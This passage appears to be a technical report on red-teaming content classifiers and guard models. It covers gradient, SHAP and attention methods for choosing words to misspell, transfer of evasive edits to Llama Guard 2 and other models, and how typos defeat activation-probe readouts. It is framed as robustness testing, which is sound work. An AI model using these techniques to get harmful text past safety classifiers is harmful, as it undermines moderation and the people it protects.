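$$I_{\text{IG}}(w) = (e_w - \bar{e}_w) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_w} F\big(\bar{e} + \alpha (e - \bar{e})\big)\, d\alpha$$

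The program approximates the integral with a sum over perhaps 50 points, so it needs 50 gradients instead of one. *More Than Words* (2021) notes that more points give a better approximation. SmoothGrad also averages many gradients, but it computes each one at the real text with a little random noise added.

SHAP needs only the classifier's outputs, so it belongs with the query methods, but it makes a useful comparison here. A word's SHAP value is how much the score rises when that word is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the words one by one to an empty text. An exact calculation has to score every subset of the words, which means 32 texts for the toy sentence and about $10^{15}$ for a sentence of fifty words, so programs use a sample of subsets instead. *More Than Words* cites a rule of thumb from the SHAP software of at least 2,048 subsets.

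The toy classifier that counts "idiot" only once per text shows the difference between these methods. It gives "You idiot, you complete idiot" a $z$ of 2.4. The shares, measured in $z$ from an empty text, are:

| Method | Each "you" | "complete" | Each "idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| SHAP | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

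When both insults are present, removing or slightly weakening one doesn't change the classifier's score, so deletion and the plain gradient both score it zero. Along the path used by integrated gradients, the two insults together count for less than one whole "idiot" until halfway. Each has a slope of 3.2 in that first half and zero in the second, for an average of 1.6. In SHAP, each "idiot" is added before the other in half of the orders and raises the score by 3.2 when it is, so it also averages 1.6. Both methods therefore rank the two insults first, ahead of the words that deletion ranking wrongly put at the top.

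Attention weights offer another source. In models like BERT, each layer rebuilds every token's activations as a weighted mixture of the others, and the attention weights say how much each one contributes. Attention rollout follows these mixtures through all the layers. It averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix $I$, because half of every token's information is assumed to pass straight through, and multiplies the results:

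$$R = \hat{A}^{(1)} \times \dots \times \hat{A}^{(L)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

A word's score is the total attention weight its tokens receive. These weights show where the information came from but not which label it supported, so a name needed to interpret the sentence may score higher than the insult. Methods such as Grad-SAM address this by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient.

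### Comparisons with randomly chosen words

Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, tested six of these methods on three Polish classifiers, PolBERT, HerBERT and a Polish RoBERTa. The tasks were judging the sentiment of reviews, finding unfair clauses in contracts and detecting cyberbullying in tweets. The researchers used each method to rank the words in a text, then put an error of a given type into each of the top one to ten. Since the type of error was the same for every method, any difference between methods came from the choice of words.

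The table shows the attack success rate for keyboard typos in one word and in ten words, averaged over the datasets. HerBERT's averages exclude the cyberbullying dataset because the model failed to learn that task.

| How the method chose the words | PolBERT, 1 / 10 words | HerBERT, 1 / 10 words | RoBERTa, 1 / 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.7% / 18.8% | 3.3% / 16.3% | 5.3% / 24.9% |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 7.0% / 23.0% | 3.3% / 13.9% | 3.8% / 21.6% |
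| Integrated gradients | 4.4% / 14.9% | 2.9% / 12.6% | 4.5% / 21.9% |
| Attention rollout | 3.0% / 17.1% | 2.4% / 13.0% | 2.7% / 17.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 3.0% / 11.1% | 2.6% / 8.7% | 3.1% / 13.2% |
| Plain gradient | 3.1% / 10.6% | 2.7% / 8.8% | 2.9% / 13.5% |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that SHAP had the highest success rate and that choosing words with plain gradients or SmoothGrad worked about as well as choosing them at random. SHAP did best on HerBERT and RoBERTa, but on PolBERT the combination of attention and gradients beat it for nine of the ten error types when ten words were changed. Averaged over the three networks, the success rates for ten keyboard typos were almost equal, at 20.0% for SHAP and 19.5% for the combination. The chart comparing plain gradients and SmoothGrad with random choice shows the random control as a dotted line without printed values, so exactly how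 small their advantage was is unknown.

SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave nearly identical results throughout, which suggests that noise in the gradient is not the main problem. Integrated gradients did better on all three networks. That would be expected if the plain gradient often understates the importance of words whose effect has levelled off, but the experiment does not test this explanation directly.

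The cyberbullying results are the closest to content moderation. Every method succeeded on only 1 to 3% of those texts, averaged over all types of error and numbers of words. The low rates may be due more to the test set than to the classifiers. HerBERT gave every tweet the same label and was right 86.6% of the time, so about 87% of the tweets belong to one class, presumably the harmless one. The success rate counts label changes in either direction, but typos seldom make a harmless tweet look like bullying. Even if every bullying tweet had gone undetected after editing, the success rate against RoBERTa could not have exceeded about 15% without new false alarms. A success rate for bullying tweets alone would show whether the choice of words to edit mattered.

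Plain gradients did better in an experiment by Sun and colleagues on English film reviews, where one typo in the word with the largest gradient did more than three times as much damage as one in a random word. The English texts were single sentences, in which one word often decides the sentiment, while many of the Polish texts are longer reviews or contract clauses. The two experiments also differ in language and network, so they do not show which difference matters.

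Tuck and Verma took texts edited by TextFooler, DeepWordBug or a third method and tested which word rankings put the altered words near the top. Gradients did this significantly better than attention, Grad-SAM or chance. They also trained a detector that masks the top 20 words one by one and measures how far the model's activations move. On news items that TextFooler had edited to attack RoBERTa, the detector scored 0.887 with gradient ranking, 0.796 with attention rollout and 0.775 with random words.

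This is evidence that plain gradients carry some information about words. But finding a word that has already been replaced is a different task from choosing which word to replace. All the texts in the test had fooled the model, and a replacement may have a large gradient because it has just pushed the text across the threshold, even if the original word did not have one.

### Guided and random replacements at the same positions

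Chan and colleagues isolated the choice of replacement by drawing the positions at random in 300 passages of Wikipedia text. For each position, they used gradients to shortlist the 50 tokens with the highest HotFlip estimates, tried each in the model, and kept the best one if it did more damage than the original. As a control, they put a random token from the whole vocabulary in every position that the guided method had changed.

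The models were from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families of language models, not content classifiers. They were scored by the average negative log probability assigned to each next token, which is higher when the text is harder to predict. GPT-2 scored 3.92 on the unedited passages.

| Model | 5% of tokens, guided | 5%, random | 30%, guided | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
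| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

Guided replacements did more damage than random ones in every comparison. The largest gap, 2.51 for GPT-2 at 30%, means the typical next token became about 12 times less probable than under random replacement. At 5%, the gaps were between 0.53 and 0.65, so the typical next token was a little less than twice as improbable.

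Guided and random edits differed much less in their effect on the text that the models went on to write. On the paper's 0-to-1 scale for changes in output, guided edits to 30% of the tokens shifted the output by 0.61 to 0.64, and random edits shifted it by 0.57 or 0.58. The guided method chose edits to raise the loss, so loss is the measure most favourable to it. The loss also seems to include the inserted tokens, and a token that is hard to predict would raise it even if the model predicted the rest of the text just as well. A content classifier's verdict does not include a score for how hard the inserted tokens are to predict, so the gap in loss does not show how large the gap would be for classification.

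Because the positions were matched, the place of the edit cannot explain the difference, but this does not show that the gradient caused it. The guided method tried up to 50 tokens at each position, while the control tried one. If the effects of random tokens followed a normal distribution, the best of 50 would on average lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, even without a gradient. Chan and colleagues' test of the shortlist suggests that the number of tokens tried matters a great deal. With GPT-2 at 30%, using only the gradient's first choice gave a loss of 8.91, not far above the random control's 8.52. Lengthening the shortlist to 100 tokens raised the loss to 11.65.

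The comparison between 8.91 and 8.52 is rough because the number of accepted edits may differ. Still, most of the advantage appeared only when the method ran the model on many candidates. To measure how much the gradient adds to this search, testers of content classifiers could easily include a control that draws 50 tokens at random, runs the model on each and keeps the best. Without that control, "gradient-guided" may be a misleading name for a method that works mostly by trying many candidates.

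In Gil's experiment, the gradient's first choice was far better than chance. This is compatible with the GPT-2 result, because a character can change into fewer than a hundred others, while GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, many of them far from the original, where a straight-line estimate is least reliable. Gil's method could also choose which positions to edit, and much of its success may have come from finding the letters of the insult.

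### What the gradient adds to score queries

Yoo and colleagues compared gradient size with deletion and random order as ways to choose which words to replace with synonyms, keeping everything else the same. All three methods used the classifier's scores to pick each synonym. The table shows some of their results for BERT, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

| Texts and source of replacements | Deletion ranking | Gradient ranking | Random order |
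|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, HowNet | 91.9% (364) | 77.6% (189) | 72.3% (279) |
| Yelp reviews, word embeddings | 33.7% (189) | 33.2% (55) | 29.9% (61) |
| Film review sentences, HowNet | 53.6% (59) | 56.6% (46) | 48.8% (49) |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), HowNet | 84.8% (47) | 68.4% (25) | 82.6% (30) |

Gradient ranking beat random order in 12 of the 15 combinations of network, dataset and replacement source, but by less than 4 percentage points in nine of those 12. The deletion and unknown-token rankings, which need only the model's scores, both did at least as well as gradient ranking in 12 of the 15 combinations. Access to the model's internals therefore rarely gave an advantage over scores alone in choosing where to edit.

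On SNLI with HowNet, gradient ranking did 14 points worse than random order, which is surprising for a search that can go on to change every word. The search may have stopped early. The paper's text says it continues until it has tried all the words, but the pseudocode ends it at the first word with no valid replacement. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, a ranking that happened to put such words first would fail early, even if it measured importance well. A repeat of the comparison could avoid this problem by making the search skip these words.

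Gradient ranking needs fewer queries than deletion ranking because it doesn't query the classifier separately for each word. On Yelp reviews with embedding replacements, it used 55 queries per success, compared with 189 for deletion ranking, and its success rate was only half a percentage point lower. But a tester who has the weights can usually run the classifier as often as time allows, so the gradient only saves computing time, and not always much. Chrabąszcz and colleagues note that gradient methods are slow on large language models and that some need more memory than is available, which applies to guard models with billions of parameters. For a short text, deleting each word in turn may be simpler and faster.

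The gradient is most useful when there are too many possible edits to try. A comment of 500 characters has tens of thousands of single-character changes, and a sentence of 20 tokens has about a million single-token replacements with GPT-2's vocabulary. A tester using queries can try only a small fraction of these, but can use the gradient to estimate the effect of all of them and make a shortlist. If the validity rules leave only ten misspellings or synonyms per word, the tester can run the classifier on all of them and has little need for the estimates.

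Access to internals also helps when a service returns rounded scores or only labels. Rounding to one decimal place hid every word's importance in the fifty-word text with three insults, but a tester with access to the toy classifier's internals can still read the weight of 3.2 for "idiot". The tester should take the gradient of $z$ or of the loss rather than of the probability, because the probability's slope is close to zero when the classifier is nearly certain, and in a large network numerical rounding can reduce it to exactly zero.

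A failed gradient search does not show that a classifier is robust. The gradient may be zero at the original text even though a larger change would reverse the verdict, as with the repeated insult. A tester with full access can also rank words by deletion or SHAP and run a beam search on the scores. For each text, the tester can count a success if any of these searches finds a valid edit, and give the random control as many tries as the searches used in total.

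## When guided edits carry over to a different classifier

A tester often has full access to some model, but not to the classifier under test. For example, a company may keep its content classifier private but build its chat service on a language model whose weights anyone can download. The tester can use gradients and word importance from that language model to edit the text, then submit the result to the classifier without ever having queried it before. The language model is the source model and the classifier is the target. Transfer is the effect of the edits on the target. As before, measuring it requires a control with random edits.

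### What two models can share

| What source and target share | Example | What could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| All their weights | The tester has a copy of the classifier | Everything, since this is a direct attack |
| The base model | A guard model fine-tuned from the language model it protects | Much of the early processing, including the repair of typos |
| The tokenizer | Two models trained separately with one vocabulary | The way a misspelling breaks into fragments |
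| The training data | An LSTM and a BERT classifier trained on the same comments | The cue words that the data made important |
| Only the task | Two companies' classifiers with different data and designs | The words that also matter to a human reader |

An activation probe comes close to the first row, because the language model itself computes the activations that the probe reads.

The rows overlap, since a guard model normally keeps its base model's tokenizer. Two classifiers trained on the same comments may still have different tokenizers, so a write-up should list everything the two models share.

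Even a shared base model does not guarantee transfer. A language model predicts the next token and has no built-in score for violations, so the tester must decide which of its outputs to attack. The tester can ask the model whether a text is safe and use the gradient of the probability of "unsafe" to look for words that matter to that judgement. Chan and colleagues instead used the gradient of GPT-2's loss on the text itself to look for replacements that make the text hard to predict. Such replacements may have little to do with the rule that the classifier enforces.

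### A second toy classifier

Suppose a second toy classifier uses the same words as the first but weights them more evenly:

$$z_2 = -2.0 + 1.5\,n_{\text{you}} + 0.9\,n_{\text{complete}} + 1.6\,n_{\text{idiot}}$$

The second classifier gives "You are a complete idiot" a $z$ of 2.0 and a probability of 0.88, close to the first classifier's 2.1 and 0.89. Misspelling "idiot" gets the sentence past the first classifier, but the second still gives it a $z$ of 0.4 and flags it.

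The first classifier ranks the words "idiot", "complete", "you". The table follows that ranking and compares it with misspelling the same number of random words:

| Words misspelled | Second classifier's z, guided | Guided success | Random success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 2 | -0.5 | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| 3 | -2.0 | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
| 4 | -2.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

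Editing two words succeeds for 3 of the 10 possible pairs, those in which both words are among the three weighted ones. The first classifier's top pair is one of these, although the best pair for the second classifier is "idiot" and "you".

The benefit of guidance depends on the number of edits. A tester who tried only one edit, or four, would wrongly conclude that the first classifier's ranking is no help against the second. Stopping the search as soon as the source's verdict changes can lead to the same mistake. Here, the search would end after the edit to "idiot", and the resulting text would not change the target's verdict, although one more edit from the same ranking would. A transfer test should therefore fix the number of edits, or continue the search until the source's score is well below its threshold.

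### The gradient-alignment account

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer through the gradients of the two models. Let $g_S$ be the gradient of the source's loss for a given input and $g_T$ the gradient of the target's loss. The tester moves the input a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the source's loss fastest. The target's loss then changes by approximately

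$$\Delta L_T \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S \rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_T \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A step of the same size along the target's own gradient would raise its loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g_T \rVert$. The cosine is therefore the share of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer, at least for small steps.

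For the two toy classifiers, the gradients of $z$ for "you", "complete" and "idiot" are their weights, and the cosine is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times 0.9 + 3.2 \times 1.6}{3.27 \times 2.37} \approx 0.79$$

A small step chosen on the first classifier thus has 79% of the effect on the second that the best step of that size would have. A random direction does much worse in a real model. If an embedding has 768 numbers, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient averages zero, with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04, so even a cosine of 0.2 would be far better than chance.

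The formula also contains the length of $g_T$. A target whose loss rises steeply is vulnerable to edits from many sources, including poorly aligned ones, so a high transfer rate may be due more to the target than to what it shares with the source. Transfer also depends on the source's loss surface. If that surface is very irregular, the gradient describes it only close to one text, and the direction it gives may be useless for another model. Demontis's group therefore relates transfer to the source model's complexity as well as to alignment.

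This account fits text less well than images, because replacing a word may be too large a step for the estimate to hold. Two language models may also have embeddings of different lengths, or embeddings that use the same numbers to represent different things, and then the cosine between their gradients is meaningless. A tester can still compare the two models' importance scores for whole words. For the toy classifiers, these scores would match on "idiot" but differ on the order of the other two words.

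### From small toxicity classifiers to Llama Guard 2

Among transfers with detailed text results, the one between the least similar models is from small toxicity classifiers to a guard model. Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on two datasets, the Wikipedia comments and ToxiGen, a collection of GPT-3-written statements about minority groups. They attacked each classifier on 7,400 texts with a gradient search through the embeddings, using BERT to propose replacement words. They then gave the edited texts to Llama Guard 2.

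| Source classifier | Success on the source | Transfer, all texts | Transfer, toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 67.9% | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia comments | 32.6% | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 69.1% | 14.6% | 42.2% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 60.8% | 8.3% | 30.8% |

The paper's claim that the attacks reduced all four classifiers to "near-zero accuracy" needs correction. The accuracy figures, 0.06% to 0.21%, cover only texts on which the attack had already succeeded, so they were bound to be near zero. The success rates in the table are a better measure of the classifiers' weakness.

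Those rates count changes of verdict in both directions. The attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, but only 583 of the 7,400 Wikipedia comments were toxic. So at least 88% of the successes were harmless comments that BERT flagged after editing.

Llama Guard 2's low transfer rates on the Wikipedia comments are weak evidence that it is robust, because it caught only about 38 of the 583 toxic comments before they were edited. That small sample also makes the rates for toxic comments, 26.3% and 18.9%, uncertain.

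ToxiGen suits Llama Guard 2's categories better, because they include hate. Edits chosen on BERT changed Llama Guard 2's verdict on 42.2% of the toxic texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call the overall transfer negligible, but the result on toxic texts matters more for a content classifier, and 42.2% is far from negligible. The experiment has no random control, so it is unclear how much of the 42.2% came from BERT's guidance. Llama Guard 2 was right on only 68.5% of the unedited ToxiGen texts, so it may be close to its threshold on many of the texts it got right.

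Besides the chosen word replacements, the editing may also have converted the texts to lower case. The printed examples are in lower case after editing, as in "your terms" for "Your observations". The version of BERT used here ignores capitals, while Llama Guard 2 does not. A fair control would put the same number of random replacement words into each text and also convert it to lower case.

The paper concludes that transfer depends on the dataset, not the architecture. The dataset clearly matters, but on both datasets, edits chosen on BERT transferred about 1.7 times as often as those chosen on RoBERTa. The source model's design may explain this difference, or the BERT attacks may have changed more words. Matching the number of edits would help separate these explanations.

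Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attacked Llama Guard 2 directly to show that it is vulnerable when the attacker has its weights. They report success on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen texts (80.45%). The search altered the embeddings of the user's text and used the probabilities of the first output token to measure progress. Their general description of the method includes converting the altered embeddings back to real tokens, but they don't confirm that they did this in this experiment. If they didn't, the 80.45% would measure success with altered embeddings rather than real text.

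The figure also cannot be an attack success rate in the usual sense unless the researchers selected the texts beforehand. Llama Guard 2 was about 69% accurate on ToxiGen, so it would have classified about 1,380 of 2,000 texts correctly. The gap between 80.45% and 14.6% therefore does not measure how much effectiveness the attack lost in transfer. Measuring that would require a direct attack on Llama Guard 2 that produces real text, with successes counted in the same way.

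### One small model's ranking on three large ones

Chrabąszcz and colleagues transferred only the choice of words to edit, since the errors themselves did not depend on any model. They tested three larger language models, Bielik, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the Polish texts with errors in the words that SHAP had ranked highest on RoBERTa. The larger models received only instructions for each task, whereas RoBERTa had been trained on it.

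The table shows each large model's accuracy on unedited text, followed by the attack success rate for keyboard typos, averaged over one to ten words.

| Task | Bielik | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair contract clauses | 54% / 28.5% | 54% / 7.6% | 45% / 33.3% |
| Product reviews | 50% / 19.6% | 49% / 17.5% | 47% / 34.6% |
| Cyberbullying | 65% / 45.2% | 82% / 34.8% | 87% / 14.8% |
| Medical and hotel reviews | 40% / 30.2% | 68% / 2.8% | 69% / 5.1% |
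| Product and university reviews | 33% / 43.2% | 66% / 7.5% | 67% / 13.7% |

Averaged over the five tasks, these edits succeeded 33% of the time on Bielik, 20% on Llama and 14% on Mistral, compared with 17% on RoBERTa, the model the ranking came from. Guidance should be less effective on another model, so the higher rates on Bielik and Llama suggest that those two models were less stable than RoBERTa.

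The accuracy of Bielik and Llama also suggests this. They were right about half the time when telling fair from unfair clauses, which is what guessing between two labels would achieve. A model that guessed again after every edit would lose half of its correct answers, wherever the edits were. Even removing the Polish marks from letters, which leaves words without such marks unchanged, succeeded 14.5% of the time on Bielik and 21.9% on Llama for this task.

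Mistral's result on cyberbullying looks more like an effect of damaging particular words. Keyboard typos succeeded 34.8% of the time, while removing Polish diacritics succeeded only 1.3% of the time. But many of the typo successes were probably false alarms. Mistral classified about 820 of the 1,000 tweets correctly, and typos changed its verdict on about 285 of those. Only about 134 tweets appear to contain bullying, so more than half of the changed verdicts must have been on harmless tweets.

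The charts for the large models have no random control, and their dotted line marks the 5% success rate above which Chrabąszcz and colleagues call a model non-robust. The experiment therefore shows that typos in these words can change the large models' answers, but not that choosing words by RoBERTa's ranking works better than choosing them at random. The researchers acknowledge that a ranking from the large models themselves might differ.

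### Place and replacement

The choice of which word to edit should transfer between classifiers more readily than the choice of replacement. Classifiers that enforce similar rules have to respond to many of the same words, because those words make the text a violation. The effect of a particular misspelling depends more on how each classifier's tokenizer splits it and which misspellings the classifier saw in training.

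Suppose the second toy classifier has learned to recognise a word when two neighbouring letters are swapped, but no other kind of typo. The first classifier gives every misspelling a weight of 0, so a search on it might settle on swaps. With an edit budget of two words and the six typo operations from the earlier table, drawn independently for each word, the success rates on the second classifier are:

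| | Replacement from the source (swap) | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Place from the source | 0% | 69% |
| Random place | 0% | 21% |

A random typo is something other than a swap five times in six, so both words lose their weight 25 times in 36, or 69% of the time. The source's choice of typo is harmful even though its choice of words is useful. A tester who transferred both would see 0% and might wrongly conclude that the two classifiers had nothing in common.

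Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, come closer to testing whether the choice of which words to edit carries over between real classifiers. To avoid the queries that TextFooler uses to rank words, they trained a substitute model on texts from a similar field, such as restaurant and business reviews when the target classified film reviews. One part of the substitute, the selector, learned to pick a few words from which another part could predict the label. They used the selector's scores to rank the words to replace in each text, then chose synonyms by querying the target, as TextFooler does.

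| Target and texts | Accuracy after attack, own / transferred ranking | Words changed, own / transferred | Queries, own / transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, long film reviews (IMDB) | 11.9% / 11.3% | 18.7 / 22.0 | 981 / 874 |
| BERT, film review sentences (MR) | 13.6% / 13.3% | 4.2 / 4.8 | 182 / 184 |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 0.6% / 0.6% | 5.8 / 9.1 | 444 / 405 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.0% / 0.1% | 7.6 / 11.3 | 500 / 441 |

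The accuracy figures are almost identical, but a worse ranking mainly affects the number of words changed, as with random order. The transferred ranking required between 14% and 57% more changes in each of the paper's eight comparisons.

The extra changes also offset much of the reduction in queries. An IMDB review averages 215 words, so the substitute eliminated roughly 215 ranking queries per review. But total queries fell by only 107 for BERT and 40 for the convolutional network, which suggests that the search used the rest to try synonyms for more words.

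Hossam and colleagues did not include a random word order for comparison. In Yoo and colleagues' experiment on Yelp reviews, random order changed 47% more words than deletion ranking. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but with an increase of 57%, the transferred ranking could have been little better than chance for some targets. The reported results also use whichever substitute dataset worked best against each target. Someone without access to the target could not make that choice, so the results are somewhat optimistic for pure transfer.

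The paper also reports that changing the substitute's design changed how well the attack worked, so the ranking reflects the source model as well as the text. These results are compatible with the idea that the choice of where to edit transfers better than the choice of replacement, but they do not test it. A test would require measuring all four combinations in the toy table on the same targets.

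### Similar representations, similar weaknesses

If two models process text in similar ways, their weaknesses may be similar too. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, compared the activations of 20 language models using a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For a set of $N$ prompts, it makes one table per model of how similar the activations for each pair of prompts are. After centring the tables (subtracting their row and column averages), it computes how closely they match:

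$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^{(1)}_{ij} K^{(2)}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \big(K^{(1)}_{ij}\big)^2 \; \sum_{i,j} \big(K^{(2)}_{ij}\big)^2}}$$

$K^{(1)}_{ij}$ is the centred similarity of prompts $i$ and $j$ in the first model. A CKA of 1 means both models arrange the prompts in the same way, and a CKA near 0 means the arrangements are unrelated. Because CKA compares tables of prompt similarities, it works for models with different numbers of activations, unlike the cosine between gradients.

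The researchers then counted how often adversarial inputs prepared on one chat model made a second model answer requests it should refuse. Among 13 models from three families, they calculated the rank correlation between how similar two models were and how often the inputs transferred between them. A correlation of 1 means that more similar pairs always had more transfer, and -1 means that they always had less.

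| Measure of similarity | Pairs within a family | Pairs across families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.910 | -0.336 |
| Variance explained | +0.722 | -0.509 |
| Representational similarity analysis | +0.739 | -0.685 |
| Distance ratio | +0.571 | -0.298 |

Within a family, models with more similar representations shared more weaknesses. Across families, the correlation was negative on all four measures, so similarity is not a general predictor of transfer. Models in one family often share a tokenizer or ancestors, and either could increase both similarity and transfer. The model pairs are also not independent, since each model appears in several of them.

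Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. On Mistral, transfer fell from 36% to about 1%. A further test weakens this result as evidence that shared representations cause transfer. When they removed the part of the training that pushes the representations apart and kept the rest, transfer fell to 0%, even though the similarity on harmful prompts was 0.58, compared with 0.28 under the full training. That version also refused many more harmless requests, so the fall in transfer may have come from a greater tendency to refuse.

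All these results concern chat models that decide whether to answer, which is a different task from classifying text. They give a tester some reason to try source models from the target's family first, but they don't provide an estimate of how well edits would transfer to a guard model.

Image changes guided by one guard model can fail almost completely on others. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the pixels of harmless photographs so that a guard model would flag them. They used each of four guard models in turn to guide the changes, then tested every set of images on all four. The changes succeeded 75.6 to 85.9% of the time on the guard model that had guided them and 0.7 to 3.7% of the time on the others.

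Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the different image encoders in the four models. That is plausible, though they did not test guard models that share an encoder. Transfer was also below 4% between the two models they describe as similar in architecture, so a broadly similar design was not enough for strong transfer.

These results may not predict what happens with text. An image search can adjust thousands of pixels by amounts that suit one encoder, while a text search must use real characters or words, and some of those words matter to every classifier. The image edits also had the opposite aim, making harmless content look like a violation. If text classifiers rely on the same cue word, edits to it could transfer far more than this matrix suggests.

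### How to test transfer

A transfer test needs several source models and several targets, and every target should receive the same edited texts from a given source. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) follows this plan outside content moderation. The source was a decision-tree model that classified network traffic records. The targets were seven language models that read the records as text, another decision-tree model called LightGBM, and a small neural network. The study also measured how often each target agreed with the source on unedited records.

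Agreement with the source was a poor guide to transfer. On one dataset, LightGBM agreed with the source on 93% of records, but the edits succeeded against it only about 8% of the time. On the same dataset, the edits succeeded against the language models 54% of the time, even though those models agreed with the source on only 25 to 68% of records across the datasets. The language models may have been sensitive to almost any change in the numbers. On another dataset, raising the maximum change from 1% to 50% of a feature's range increased the success rate against them only from 27.4% to 28.9%.

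The main attack started with random changes to every feature the attacker could control, then used the source model to improve them. Li does not report how well the random changes would have worked alone. A method that altered one feature at a time transferred much less often, but it may also have altered fewer features. An edit budget should therefore limit the number of places changed as well as the size of each change.

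For text, the tester can choose a set of violating texts that a target catches before editing, with the target's threshold fixed at a 1% false-positive rate. For each text, the source model chooses, say, three words and a typo for each. The random control puts three random typos into the same text under the same validity rules. The result for source $s$ and target $t$ is

$$A(s,t) = \text{guided success}(s \to t) - \text{random success}(t)$$

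The tester submits one guided version of each text to the target classifier, because choosing the best of several would use the target's own outputs. The tester can try many random versions of each text, but should average their results rather than count a success whenever any one passes. If the search uses fewer edits on some texts, the random versions of those texts should use fewer too. The count should include texts whose edits failed to change the source classifier's verdict, because dropping them would leave the easier texts and make transfer look stronger.

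An invented example shows why the subtraction matters:

| Target | Random edits | Edits from another model | Edits chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 45% | 80% |

Guidance from the other model adds 15 points on both targets, and guidance from the target itself adds 50, so 30% of the benefit of direct guidance carries over in each case. B's raw transfer rate is almost twice A's because B is weaker against typos of any kind.

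Sampling error affects a difference more than a single rate. If the guided and random results were independent, the 15-point difference for target A would be uncertain by roughly 3.4 points either way with 900 texts, and by about 11 with 90. Using the same texts for both usually reduces the error, and so does averaging over many random versions.

The choice of models determines which shared feature the test can isolate. A tester could fine-tune two base models, P and Q, on each of two sets of comments. The two P classifiers would then share a base model but not their training comments, while a P and a Q classifier trained on the same set would share only the comments. Fine-tuning P twice on the same comments with different random starts would give a pair that shares both. To isolate the tokenizer, a tester could fine-tune the fourteen models from Altıntaş and colleagues, which differ only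 in their tokenizers. The tester could run the four combinations of place and replacement in each case.

None of these studies tests whether edits chosen on a publicly available language model work better against a guard model fine-tuned from that same model than against one fine-tuned from an unrelated model. This is the comparison that would matter most to a company whose classifier protects a publicly available model. Both guard models would need the same training data, and both would also be tested with random edits of the same number and type. If guided edits beat random ones by much more on the related guard model, the shared base would itself be a weakness, and the company would have a reason to build its classifier on a different model.

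## Classifiers that read the language model's own activations

An activation probe relies on the chat model's own network, so anyone who can download that model already has nearly all of the probe. A guard model runs as a separate network, even when it is fine-tuned from a public language model.

### Training a probe and choosing where it reads

To train a probe, developers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless, run each one through the language model and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then fit a classifier to predict the labels from these numbers, leaving the language model's own weights unchanged. A linear probe that reads the activations $x$ of one token computes

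$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

and converts $s$ into a probability as the toy classifier does with $z$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to raise the probability that the probe gives to the correct labels.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

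In the language models discussed here, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the end of a message can reflect the whole message. The simplest probe therefore reads a single token there. Other probes give each token $j$ a score $s_j$ and combine the scores of all $n$ tokens:

| Readout | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Single position | $s_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ |
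| Attention | $\sum_j a_j s_j$, with learned weights that add up to 1 |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ |

The attention weights depend on the activations, so the probe can learn to give more weight to informative tokens. Attention and maximum probes often have several such units, called heads, and add up their results.

To see why the choice matters, suppose a message has ten tokens that each score 2, the threshold is 1, and a typo lowers a token's score to -4. Suppose also that the attention readout gives intact tokens ten times the weight of damaged ones.

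| Typos | Single position | Mean | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| In the last token | -4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2 |
| In five tokens, including the last | -4 | -1 | 1.5 | 2 |

One badly placed typo defeats the single-position readout, and five defeat the mean. The attention and maximum readouts still flag the message.

### Whether sharing helps or harms

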